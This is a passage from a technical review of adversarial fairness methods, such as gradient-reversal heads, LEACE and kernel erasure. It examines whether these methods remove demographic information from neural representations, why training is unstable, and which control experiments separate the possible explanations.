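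Rare words may partly explain why probes can still recover race. The researchers repeated the sentiment experiment ten times. They then compared tweets for which nearly every probe predicted the writer's race correctly with tweets for which the probes did no better than chance. The first set contained rarer words. A rare word appears in few training batches, so the reversed gradient rarely changes how the encoder represents it.

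Elazar and Goldberg also tried to strengthen the adversary with larger hidden layers, higher removal strengths and several fairness heads at once. Five heads lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task and to 54.1% for gender. For age, the best result was 53.2%, with a removal strength of 5, but task accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with the standard head. No setting worked best in every case, and some made the results worse. In the sentiment task, a removal strength of 3 raised the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at 5 the network failed to learn the task.

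They then correlated race with sentiment in the training data, which is closer to the conditions where a shortcut could form. A probe, trained and tested on balanced data, predicted race with 73.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 60.6% with the standard head. With larger heads, the probe's accuracy rose to as much as 69.4%. Five heads lowered it to 58.6%, but task accuracy fell to 71.5%, from 79.5% with ordinary training.

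### Leakage that does not carry over to new people

A year later, Elazar joined Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and other colleagues in questioning the gender and age results (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, 2019). They repeated the experiment, then tested the probes on text from other sources, including blogs, hotel reviews and a new sample of Twitter users.

After ordinary training, a probe predicted age with 67.9% accuracy on held-out tweets from the original collection, but only 50% to 51% on text from other sources. After adversarial training, the gender and age probes scored about 53% to 54% on the original collection. On the other sources they scored between 48% and 53%, apart from the age probe's 55.1% on blogs. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns specific to one sample. The sample had only 436 authors, so these patterns may have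 been the habits of particular people.

The new sources partly differ in style, and an encoder trained on tweets may represent a hotel review badly. But the gender probes were also close to chance on the new Twitter samples, where style is a less likely explanation. Barrett and colleagues accept that adversarial training does not always remove group information. They did not retest race, for which the corpus covers 2.8 million users, so the race results are the stronger part of the 2018 evidence. For gender and age, even the ordinary network may have contained little group information that applied to people outside the sample.

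### Eight methods, six datasets

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of leakage in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. They compared eight methods, including a classifier with a fairness head and gradient reversal, on six tabular datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a bank's marketing data, and two sets of census data, from Alaska and Hawaii. They weighted the task loss by 1 − γ and the fairness loss by γ, and raised γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Repeating this over 15 random splits of each dataset gave 7,920 sets of representations, and the project took about 225,000 model fits in total.

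The researchers chose the probes with automated machine learning, which tries many kinds of classifier and many settings and keeps the best. This is a harder test than a single probe, because they do not have to guess which classifier will succeed. It took another 110,000 fits.

The methods' decisions were about equally fair, and most became fairer as γ rose. On COMPAS, the classifier with the fairness head had the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Yet the automated probes could still predict the group from its representation. They could also do this for the other three methods that compute an exact, unrounded representation, at many or all values of γ. The probes' accuracy was close to chance only at high γ, and only for the four methods that add randomness to the representation or round it to a few values.

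The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the fairness head. Adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, and Cerrato and colleagues never tuned the adversary to remove group information. They chose each method's settings, apart from γ, by how well the method predicted the outcome with γ at 0.

Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a model may make fair decisions from a representation that reveals the group simply because its task head is weak. When group and outcome are correlated, the predictions of a classifier that predicts the outcome badly also differ less between groups. Alternatively, the task head may predict well and ignore the group information. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

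### The one-to-one network theorem

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the leakage. Their theorem covers networks that have no randomness and use a one-to-one activation function. The activation function is the fixed function applied to each number in a layer, and it is one-to-one if different inputs always give different outputs, as with tanh and sigmoid.

1. If every layer is one-to-one, two people with different inputs always have different representations.
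2. In principle, someone could therefore work backwards from the representation Z to the input X, so Z reveals at least as much about the group A as X does.
3. Z is computed from X alone, so it cannot reveal more.

The mutual information is therefore the same, I(Z; A) = I(X; A), at every layer and for any removal strength.

The proof assumes that whole layers are one-to-one, even when a layer outputs fewer numbers than it receives. This assumption is not always true. In the earlier coin-flip example, subtracting the group from the sum of condition and group leaves only the condition, so people with the same condition get the same representation regardless of their group.

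But the subtraction has to be exact. If the encoder subtracts only 0.99 times the group, the representation is 0 or 0.01 for people without the condition and 1 or 1.01 for people with it, so it still contains all of the group information. For a finite dataset, almost any choice of weights gives different people different representations, and training is unlikely to reach one of the exceptions exactly. The theorem therefore describes typical networks reasonably well, but it doesn't prove that removal is impossible.

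The same example shows how a network can fall outside the theorem's conditions. Rounding the representation to one decimal place leaves only 0 and 1, and the group information disappears. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has nearly the same effect. The best possible probe would then identify the group 52% of the time, and the condition would still be almost perfectly readable. Computers also round every number, although much more finely. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not one-to-one, so it can give different people the same representation.

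Cerrato and colleagues tested a ReLU version of the classifier with the fairness head, and its representation also leaked group information. The theorem cannot explain that result. It also cannot explain why probes usually do worse after adversarial training, because it applies equally to ordinary training. Adversarial training makes the information harder to extract. A weight of 0.99 instead of 0.5 makes the groups much harder to separate in practice, though the mutual information is identical.

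### Leakage in newer models

Experiments from 2026 give mixed results. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from their gene activity. The adversary was trained to predict each animal's sex and each sample's tissue, sequencing platform and source study. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. Its error rose during training and then levelled off, so it appeared to be failing at this task.

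Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, could still recover considerable information about these attributes from the frozen representation. Its accuracy mostly fell as the removal strength rose, but not steadily. The encoder used ReLU, so the one-to-one theorem does not explain this leakage either. The researchers also report that errors in predicted age tended to vary less between studies when the adversary was active. Because the attributes were still recoverable, this improvement is not evidence that complete removal helps.

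*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports similar leakage from a language model used for summarisation. Adversarial training lowered a probe's accuracy in predicting patients' recorded gender only from 76.9% to 70.0% (random guessing would give 50%). The probe was again logistic regression, a simpler classifier than the two-layer adversary it outperformed.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a fairness head. A tabular foundation model learns from many tables, then makes predictions for a new table from a few labelled rows, without further training. Kenfack and colleagues used 300,000 synthetic tables. In each one, they picked a random column as the group and trained a fairness head with gradient reversal to predict it.

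The representations were probed on income data from Alabama, with sex, race and age as groups. The average AUROC for predicting the group was 0.783 from the raw data, 0.746 from a similar model without the fairness head, and 0.542 with the head at a removal strength of 25. The head thus removed about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing. However, strong removal also reduced average accuracy across 120 prediction tasks, from 72.9% at a removal strength of 0.7 to 68.8% at 25.

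This is good evidence that a fairness head can remove most of the readily available group information, at least in one state's data. Kenfack and colleagues call their probe linear, but their description of the procedure names XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can detect non-linear patterns. If they did use XGBoost, the 0.542 result is stronger evidence than it would be with a linear probe.

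### Whether a linear probe is enough

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and compares it with a threshold. If the probe succeeds, the group information is present and easy to find, but if it fails, the information may still be there in another form. Suppose a representation has two numbers, which have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, neither sign alone helps to predict sex, and a linear probe can't reliably tell men from women, although a small network could identify everyone's sex.

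This can happen in real representations. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divided a representation into a part for the task head and a part meant to absorb group information, without using a fairness head. On the Adult data, a linear probe of the task head's part scored 60.5%, compared with 71.7% after ordinary training. A probe with hidden layers scored 78.5%, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training. The linear probe alone would have made the method appear to remove much more group information than it did. For an adversarially trained model in the same comparison, both probes scored about 80%.

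The choice of probe does not always matter much, but researchers cannot know this before trying several kinds. In Parikh and colleagues' tests of marginal alignment on Adult, linear, tree-based and neural probes all gave an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.58. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), whose method removes information without an adversary, reports accuracies from 52.9% to 57.3% for three non-linear probes of the same tweet representations. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) takes the highest accuracy from ten probes, and attributes some earlier failures to recover information to the difficulty of training the classifier rather than to successful removal.

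The linear probe was therefore strong enough for the mouse experiment, where it succeeded, but if it had failed, that would not have shown that the group information had been removed. A more flexible probe can learn the peculiarities of a small sample, so Barrett and colleagues' remedy of testing on people from another source matters more as probes become more powerful.

### Present, extractable and used information

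Group information is present if the representation has different distributions in different groups, so that the best possible classifier would predict the group better than guessing. It is extractable if a particular kind of probe, with a realistic amount of data, can predict the group for new people. It is used if the task head's predictions depend on it. Information can be present but not extractable, or extractable but not used.

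| Evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Cerrato and colleagues' theorem | Information present |
| Elazar and Goldberg's probes | Information extractable by a network with one hidden layer |
| Barrett and colleagues' tests | Information extractable from other people's text |
| Cerrato and colleagues' automated probes | Information extractable by the best of many classifiers |
| Paul, Ferrari and colleagues' probes | Information extractable by a linear classifier |
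| Kenfack and colleagues' probes | Information extractable, probably by decision trees |

None of these experiments directly measures whether the model uses the group information. Fairness gaps don't measure this either, because a model that ignores the group still makes different predictions for two groups if a feature relevant to the task is more common in one of them. A direct test would change only the group information in the representation and check whether the predictions change.

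When a finished model is applied to a new population, a group shortcut does harm only if the task head uses it. Leakage and harm can therefore differ widely, as the earlier shortcut example shows. In that example, the real feature is right 80% of the time, while the group is right 90% of the time in training but only 50% after deployment. Suppose the fairness head leaves the group in the representation but makes it unreliable, so that the representation records the wrong group for some people at random.

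| People with the wrong group recorded | Best probe's accuracy | Recorded group agrees with outcome in training | Best task head follows | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | Group | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | Group | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | Feature | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 74% | 50% | Feature | 80% | 80% |

Lowering the probe's accuracy from 100% to 90% makes the model worse on familiar data and no better in the new population. As the probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the recorded group becomes less reliable than the feature, the task head switches to the feature, and accuracy in the new population rises by thirty points. Removing more group information brings no further improvement. The feature alone allows a probe accuracy of 74%, so a fairness head would have to damage the feature to push the probe below that.

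A model can therefore leak substantial group information and still gain the full benefit expected from the shortcut argument, or leak much less and gain nothing. For the same reason, the 2018 tweet experiments provide only limited evidence about generalisation. In the balanced data, the group was unrelated to the outcome, so using the leaked information would have done little to improve the task head's predictions.

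Extractable group information matters when someone else will train a new task head on the representation, because the new head may use what the old one ignored. Shkabrii and colleagues compared linear and non-linear task heads on photographs of faces, retraining the whole model each time. With their method, the difference in positive predictions between groups was 18.3 points with a linear head and 23.1 with a non-linear one. After ordinary training, it was more than 50 points with either head. They attribute the increase from 18.3 to 23.1 to group information that only the non-linear head could use. A developer who publishes a representation therefore needs to test it with probes at least as flexible as the task heads others might attach.

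## Whether poor results come from the objective or from unstable training

Leakage and lost accuracy may come from the objective or from training. If hiding the group requires the encoder to discard useful evidence, the objective is at fault and better training could not fix the problem. But the objective may be sound and gradient reversal may fail to reach its solution, which better training could fix. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2018 that adversarial training was "hard to get right and often touchy", because wrong settings made it diverge quickly.

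### Why two opposed learners are hard to train

The smallest example has two numbers, x and y. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy small. The other controls y and tries to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps are

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 0), the first step leads to (1, 0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0.2). Every step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.005. After 100 steps, the players are 1.64 times as far away as when they started, and they continue to circle outwards. After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, they are still 5% farther away than when they started. If the players take turns updating instead, their path stays bounded but never converges.

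In a real network, each part may also have its own pull towards the solution. Suppose each player's step also includes a pull towards zero of 0.1 times its own number. The players then spiral inwards with a step size of 0.1, but outwards with a step size of 0.3. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) showed in *Domain Adversarial Training* that gradient reversal has a similar limit in general. Near a solution, it is stable only if the learning rate stays below a ceiling, which is lower when the circling is strong compared with the pull.

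They proposed a better optimiser, which takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then steps from the original position using the average of the old and new gradients. In the xy example, 100 such steps of size 0.1 increase the distance from the origin by only about 0.1%. Computing the extra gradient slowed training by less than a factor of two.

Acuna and colleagues tested this on domain adaptation from computer-generated images to real photographs. DANN's accuracy on the photographs rose from 71.7% to 73.8%, and a newer adversarial method's rose from 72.9% to 76.4% in about a third of the training steps. Poor optimisation had therefore lowered these methods' accuracy in a shifted population by two to four points. But as with DANN's other successes, the gain may not carry over to fairness heads.

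### How a fairness head fails

A head may be too weak to find the group information. Developers can update it several times for each encoder update, but this is not always enough. In the mouse experiment described earlier, extra updates did not stop a linear probe from recovering the attributes that training was meant to remove.

Another remedy is to use several heads. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, noted that heads tend to learn the same thing if only their random starting values differ. They penalised overlap between the heads' hidden layers so that each head had to find the group in a different way. They classified tweets as happy or sad, with race inferred from dialect. In the training data, 80% of the tweets followed one pattern of dialect and sentiment, while the test data were balanced, so this is a shifted test. The table gives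 averages and standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Linear probe's accuracy for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6% |
| One head | 74.3% ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3% |
| Several heads | 74.1% ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3% |
| Several diverse heads | 74.5% ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5% |
| INLP (no adversary) | 68.5% ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 2.3 | 66.6% |

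Diversity reduced the gap and roughly halved its variation between seeds. But the linear probe predicted race almost as well as after ordinary training, so more complete removal of group information cannot explain the improvement. The task head's output revealed less about race, which suggests the model used that information less.

A strong head causes a different problem. Its gradient can become much larger than the task gradient because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. In the next table, "push" means how strongly the encoder's gradient lowers the head's score for the true group, before λ and the network's weights scale it.

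| Probability the head gives the true group | Group loss | Push under gradient reversal | Push with a 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | −0.49 |

Gradient reversal barely changes the encoder when the head's prediction is confident and correct, which is when the group is easiest to identify. It changes the encoder most when the prediction is wrong. A maximum-entropy target, which trains the encoder so that the head outputs 50% for every example, reverses this pattern and stops changing the encoder once the output reaches 50%. *Learning Not to Learn* combined a similar term with gradient reversal, and the combination worked better than reversal alone on the photographs of cats and dogs.

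Raising λ gradually can also protect task learning early in training. Ganin and Lempitsky used λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. With this schedule, λ starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and is close to 1 by the halfway point. The schedule keeps the head's early, unreliable gradients small, but it doesn't help if the final λ is too high.

The last row of the push table leads to another failure. If the encoder makes the head confidently wrong about a binary group, anyone can recover the group by flipping the answer. A head that is right for only 20% of people becomes right for 80%. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, express this as

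difference in positive prediction rates = |Cov(prediction, group)| / Var(group)

Because of the absolute value, predicting the opposite group is as revealing as predicting the right one. A 50% target discourages the encoder from leading the adversary to predict the opposite group. Luo and colleagues instead keep the adversary out of the encoder's training. They choose a representation, then train an adversary on it and use separate data to calculate an upper confidence limit on the difference the adversary can produce. They reject the representation if the limit is too high.

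If λ is too high, the representation can collapse, meaning that the encoder represents nearly everyone the same way and the task head can do little more than predict the most common outcome. In the 2021 tweet experiment, raising λ from 0.01 to about 1 narrowed the gaps and improved accuracy for both dialects, but above about 16 the model became more biased again. Elazar and Goldberg's network was no longer learning the sentiment task at a removal strength of 5. Developers therefore have to search for a suitable value for each dataset, because no single value is safe for all of them.

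Results can also differ widely between random seeds. For the tweets, adding one adversarial head raised the standard deviation of the gap from 0.3 to 3.8 points, so a single run is weak evidence about the method. Averaging over seeds gives a more reliable estimate, and diverse heads reduce the variation.

### Choosing when to stop and which model to keep

Han and colleagues chose λ for the tweets by accuracy and fairness on validation data, and kept the version of each model that did best on those data. The validation data in this benchmark are balanced, like the test data. A developer who has only data like the training set would see a different ranking. We can calculate accuracy on such data from the reported accuracies and gaps if we assume that the errors follow the pattern in the training data.

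| Method | Balanced data (reported) | Data like the training set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 83.6% |
| One head | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| Several diverse heads | 74.5% | 79.5% |

The diverse heads score three points higher on the shifted test and four points lower on familiar data. As in the earlier shortcut example, selecting models by their accuracy on familiar data would hide the gain.

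Adversarial training can also appear to raise or lower accuracy slightly depending on the metric used to select models. In *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained part-of-speech taggers with an adversary for age and compared the five most accurate models with the five fairest. With one way of choosing the adversary's training examples, median accuracy was 83.9% for the most accurate models and 83.5% for the fairest, against 83.6% without an adversary. These differences are weak evidence either way, because the test set had only 600 sentences and the researchers appear to have picked the models by their results on it.

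Choosing the epoch with the best validation accuracy can favour an unstable method. Suppose a model's validation accuracy varies randomly from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of one point. If the epochs are independent, the best of 60 will look about 2.3 points better than the average, even though the model is no better at that epoch. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the gain is only about 0.2. Reporting results on separate test data removes this advantage.

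### Linear erasure without an adversary

If instability were the main problem, removing group information without an adversary should avoid the loss of accuracy. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) offers a direct test because its method computes the edit with a formula. The method relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the group if, and only if, the average representation is the same in every group. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a linear classifier and a convex loss, replacing each person's representation with their group's average cannot raise the expected loss. If the averages are identical, the classifier then receives the same input for everyone and cannot distinguish the groups.

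The method rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the group, and reverses the rescaling. For two groups, it removes only one direction. Among all linear edits that equalise the groups' averages, this one changes the representation least. A non-linear classifier may still be able to predict the group from the edited representation.

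On short biographies, editing the representations lowered accuracy at predicting profession from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the task head on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The model lost one to two points of accuracy even though there was no adversary to destabilise training.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which treats the condition and is a known shortcut for detecting it. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. The researchers compared standard LEACE with a class-conditional version that equalises the group averages only among patients with the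 same diagnosis. Both methods use a formula and leave the encoder frozen.

| | No removal | Standard LEACE | Class-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease AUROC, linear task head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Disease AUROC, non-linear task head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Changing the target cut the linear task head's loss by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042, while the tube was equally hard to identify within each diagnosis. This is strong evidence that the objective can cause most of the damage by itself. The conditional version also did better on images without a tube, so its gain did not come only from preserving the shortcut. The non-linear head's small loss does not show that removing the tube information completely would do little harm, because non-linear classifiers could still recover much of it.

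He and colleagues could also predict the loss. Let β be the difference in how common the outcome is with and without the attribute, here 0.77. Let Δ be the distance between positive and negative cases within a group, measured in standard deviations of the task head's score. If Δ is the same in both groups and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC for pairs that fit the association becomes

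Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

Without erasure, the AUROC within a group is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This was 0.886 for patients without a tube. The formula then predicts an AUROC of 0.61 for distinguishing treated patients with a collapsed lung from people with neither the condition nor a tube, which matches the measured value.

They repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, with four encoders. A fuller version of the calculation, using only measurements made before erasure, predicted the loss on pairs from different groups to within about 0.003 on average. Nearly all of that loss came from the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, where the conditional version removed about two-thirds of it. Over all 85 attribute pairs, the conditional version's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

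### Kernel methods and distribution matching

Linear erasure may fail because it removes only linear differences between groups, so kernel methods look for non-linear ones as well. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) passes the representation through a fixed layer of random cosine functions. It computes averages and other statistics for each group there, finds the directions in which the groups differ, and removes them. The rest of the model trains on what remains, with its usual loss and no adversary.

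They compared this with other methods on the biographies, using three seeds. RLACE searches for the directions to remove by training against a linear adversary, and KCE uses a kernel-based one. The gap is the root-mean-square difference in true positive rates across professions.

| Method | Adversary | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 80.1% ± 0.0 | 19.6 ± 0.1 |
| RLACE | Linear | 79.8% ± 0.1 | 16.2 ± 0.1 |
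| KCE | Kernel | 78.2% ± 2.3 | 16.3 ± 3.1 |
| LEACE | None | 79.4% ± 0.0 | 13.0 ± 0.1 |
| KINDER | None | 82.1% ± 0.1 | 14.3 ± 0.7 |

KCE's results varied widely, which supports the complaint about instability. But LEACE lost slightly more accuracy than RLACE, its adversarial counterpart, so avoiding an adversary was not enough to protect accuracy. KINDER gained two points, but part of the gain may come from the new features its cosine layer gives the task head.

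KINDER's other results are closer to neutral. In a single run on tweets, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%, but the worst gap in true positive rates shrank from 25.6 to 16.7 points. On hospital records, accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 91.9% for ordinary training. When Mogharabin and colleagues replaced KINDER's own task head with a linear one, accuracy dropped to 80.6%. An evaluation that swaps the task head can therefore make removing group information appear to reduce accuracy substantially.

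On the same hospital records, FR-Train, which does use an adversary, reached 91.7% over three seeds, 0.3 points below ordinary training. Its race gap had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 8.3 for KINDER, so large differences between seeds also occur without adversarial training.

KINDER also leaves much of the group information in place. On the tweets, a version that removed more directions than the basic one still left 43% of the dependence between representation and race, as measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the linear and non-linear correlations that a kernel can detect. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* describes a method that gradually reduces the HSIC between representation and group while preserving the HSIC between representation and task. It still finds a trade-off between erasure and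 task performance, but a milder one for the representations of more capable language models. Some of the loss in task performance therefore depends on how far the encoder has already separated group information from task information.

Distribution-matching penalties are a third approach. The best known is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the groups' averages after a kernel has mapped the representations into a richer space. The developer adds this distance to the task loss, so the fairness term needs no second network. *Fairness Reprogramming* (2022) used MMD to test whether instability alone explained an adversarial baseline's poor results. On online comments, the paper's own method still beat the baseline after MMD replaced the adversarial loss, both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning, so instability was not the whole explanation.

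These penalties can also be too strong. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022), a weight of 1.0 gave the highest task accuracy and the lowest probe accuracy on German credit data, and heavier weights sometimes left more group information. Parikh and colleagues also saw larger losses without an adversary when they used fair normalising flows to align whole groups rather than groups within each outcome.

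Unstable training is a better explanation when group and outcome are unrelated, because a model can then remove information about the group without removing information about the outcome. In Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, which were balanced so that sentiment was unrelated to dialect, adding a fairness head still lowered sentiment accuracy by almost three points. Different base rates cannot explain that loss, so imperfect training is the more likely cause, although sentiment may also have been easier to detect in one dialect than in the other.

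## Whether the benefit comes from the fairness task or from any extra constraint

A fairness head may improve a model for reasons other than hiding the group. It also adds a second loss and restricts what the encoder can store, which may reduce overfitting regardless of which attribute the head predicts. To show that the fairness task itself helps, researchers have to compare the head with constraints that do not hide the group.

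### How an auxiliary task normally helps

In multitask learning, the extra prediction is called an auxiliary task. Caruana (1994), in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation*, identified five ways related tasks can help each other. In one, which Caruana called eavesdropping, two tasks need the same feature but one uses it in a simpler way. The network learns the feature for the simpler task, and the harder task can then use it.

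Suppose a network has to detect an enlarged heart, which requires comparing the widths of the heart and chest. A few hundred labelled cases may be too few to learn this comparison. If a second head predicts sex, partly from the size of the chest, the encoder learns to measure the chest, and the disease prediction can use that measurement.

Gradient reversal penalises the encoder for measuring the chest, because the measurement reveals the patient's sex, whereas a cooperative head rewards it. If the features shared by the two tasks matter most, a cooperative head should improve the model and a reversed head should make it worse. If the group is a harmful shortcut, the reversed head should work better than the cooperative one.

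The cooperative and reversed heads can also have the same effect. In *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) trained a speech recogniser on 81.5 hours of recordings from 283 people, with a second head that identified the speaker. On the test set, the recogniser got 5.9% of words wrong with ordinary training, 5.7% to 5.9% with the cooperative head, depending on the layer it was attached to, and 5.6% to 5.8% with the reversed head. On a second set of recordings, it did slightly worse with either head than with ordinary training.

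Adi and colleagues suggest that both heads act as regularisers. That would explain why opposite gradients gave similar results, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two heads also had different weights, 0.5 for the cooperative head and at most 0.2 for the reversed one.

### The controls that would separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts for four kinds of training. For the shortcut explanation, "helps" means smaller fairness gaps or higher accuracy in a shifted population, because removing a working shortcut usually lowers accuracy on data like the training data.

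| Explanation | Cooperative head | Fairness head | Reversed head for a random or irrelevant attribute | Ordinary regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the group teaches useful features | Helps | Harms | No effect | No effect |
| The group is a shortcut | Harms or no effect | Helps | No effect | Little effect |
| Any constraint reduces overfitting | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The fairness head could be compared with an ordinary regulariser such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The two should be equally strong, and one way to match them is to adjust both until they lower accuracy on the training data by the same amount.

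A head that predicts random labels is an especially informative control, because even meaningless labels can improve a model. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a head that predicts a fixed random label for each training image. The head can succeed only if the network has memorised individual images, so penalising its success discourages memorisation. The penalty improved an image classifier's accuracy on test images. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every epoch, there was nothing to memorise and the improvement disappeared. The gain therefore came from reduced memorisation rather than a side effect such as smaller internal numbers.

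On a small dataset, a fairness head can memorise which group each person belongs to, so reversing its gradient might help prevent memorisation. On a large dataset, the head will probably rely on general signs of sex or age, so reversing its gradient should have less of this effect.

*Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) studies a related kind of head, which predicts the source an example comes from. It softens the head's training targets, so that the correct source counts as likely instead of certain. Even with random or partly known source labels, the softened version lost little performance and still beat the standard version. But softening also makes training more stable, so this comparison does not isolate the value of correct labels.

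### From a cooperative age head to an adversarial one

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied the sign and strength of the head's gradient. They trained networks to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, with a second head that predicted the patient's age. A multiplier scaled the age head's gradient before it reached the encoder. Positive values trained the encoder to help the head predict age, negative values reversed the gradient and trained it to hinder the head, and zero trained it on effusion alone. They trained 125 networks, using 25 multipliers with five random seeds each.

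They then froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to predict age. After ordinary training, the probe's average error was 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age has an error of 6.4. The multipliers moved the probe's error across most of this range, so the experiment covered both strong and weak encoding of age.

To measure fairness, the researchers fitted curves of the true and false positive rates against age and averaged the steepness of the two curves. A steepness of 0.01 means the odds change by a factor of e^(0.01 × 10), or about 11%, per decade of age. Ordinary networks had values between 0.01 and 0.02.

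Strengthening the age information beyond its ordinary level barely changed AUROC for effusion, so predicting age was not a useful auxiliary task here. Weakening the age information made the networks slightly fairer but lowered AUROC.

Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment on two altered versions of the data. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without it. The researchers created a biased version by dropping some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it, which widened the difference to 11.2 years. They also created a balanced version, in which the ages in the two classes were roughly the same.

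On the biased data, ordinary training gave a slightly higher AUROC than on the original data (0.901 versus 0.882) but much less fair predictions. Gradient reversal roughly halved the fairness gap and lowered AUROC only slightly. On the balanced data, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.883 and was already fairer than on the original data. Changing the amount of age information there had no significant effect on fairness.

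The next table gives the rank correlation between how strongly a network encodes the attribute and how unfair it is. A value of 1 means that networks that encode the attribute more strongly are always less fair, and 0 means there is no consistent relation.

| Condition and attribute | Difference in average age between classes | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
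| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | not applicable | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

Training on the balanced data is close to the irrelevant-attribute control, because the head is the same but age no longer helps to predict effusion. A general constraint should work about equally well whether or not age and effusion are related. The head affected fairness only when they were related, which favours the shortcut explanation. But the networks trained on balanced data were already almost fair, so no method could have made them much fairer.

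The amount of age information alone did not determine fairness. Among networks whose probes predicted age with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the odds changed by 47% per decade after training on biased data and by 1.6% after training on balanced data.

When the task was detecting an enlarged heart, the head predicted whether the patient was Black or White. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger equalised-odds gaps, and some networks were fairer than the ordinary ones with no loss of AUROC. The overall correlation between race encoding and the gaps is unlikely to be due to chance, though with more than 120 networks to choose from, a few might look better by chance.

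Acne is a useful contrast because it is strongly related to age. The skin-image networks encoded age and were much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but changing how much age information they encoded had no significant effect on this gap. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes of such gaps, such as a condition looking different in one group or poorer labels. A fairness head would not correct these.

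These experiments support a specific effect on fairness, but they give no sign that reversal improves accuracy for effusion. The sample sizes reported for the biased and balanced versions suggest that the test data had the same altered relation between age and effusion as the training data. If so, the AUROC figures would not reveal a gain in a new population.

### Constraints that do not use group labels

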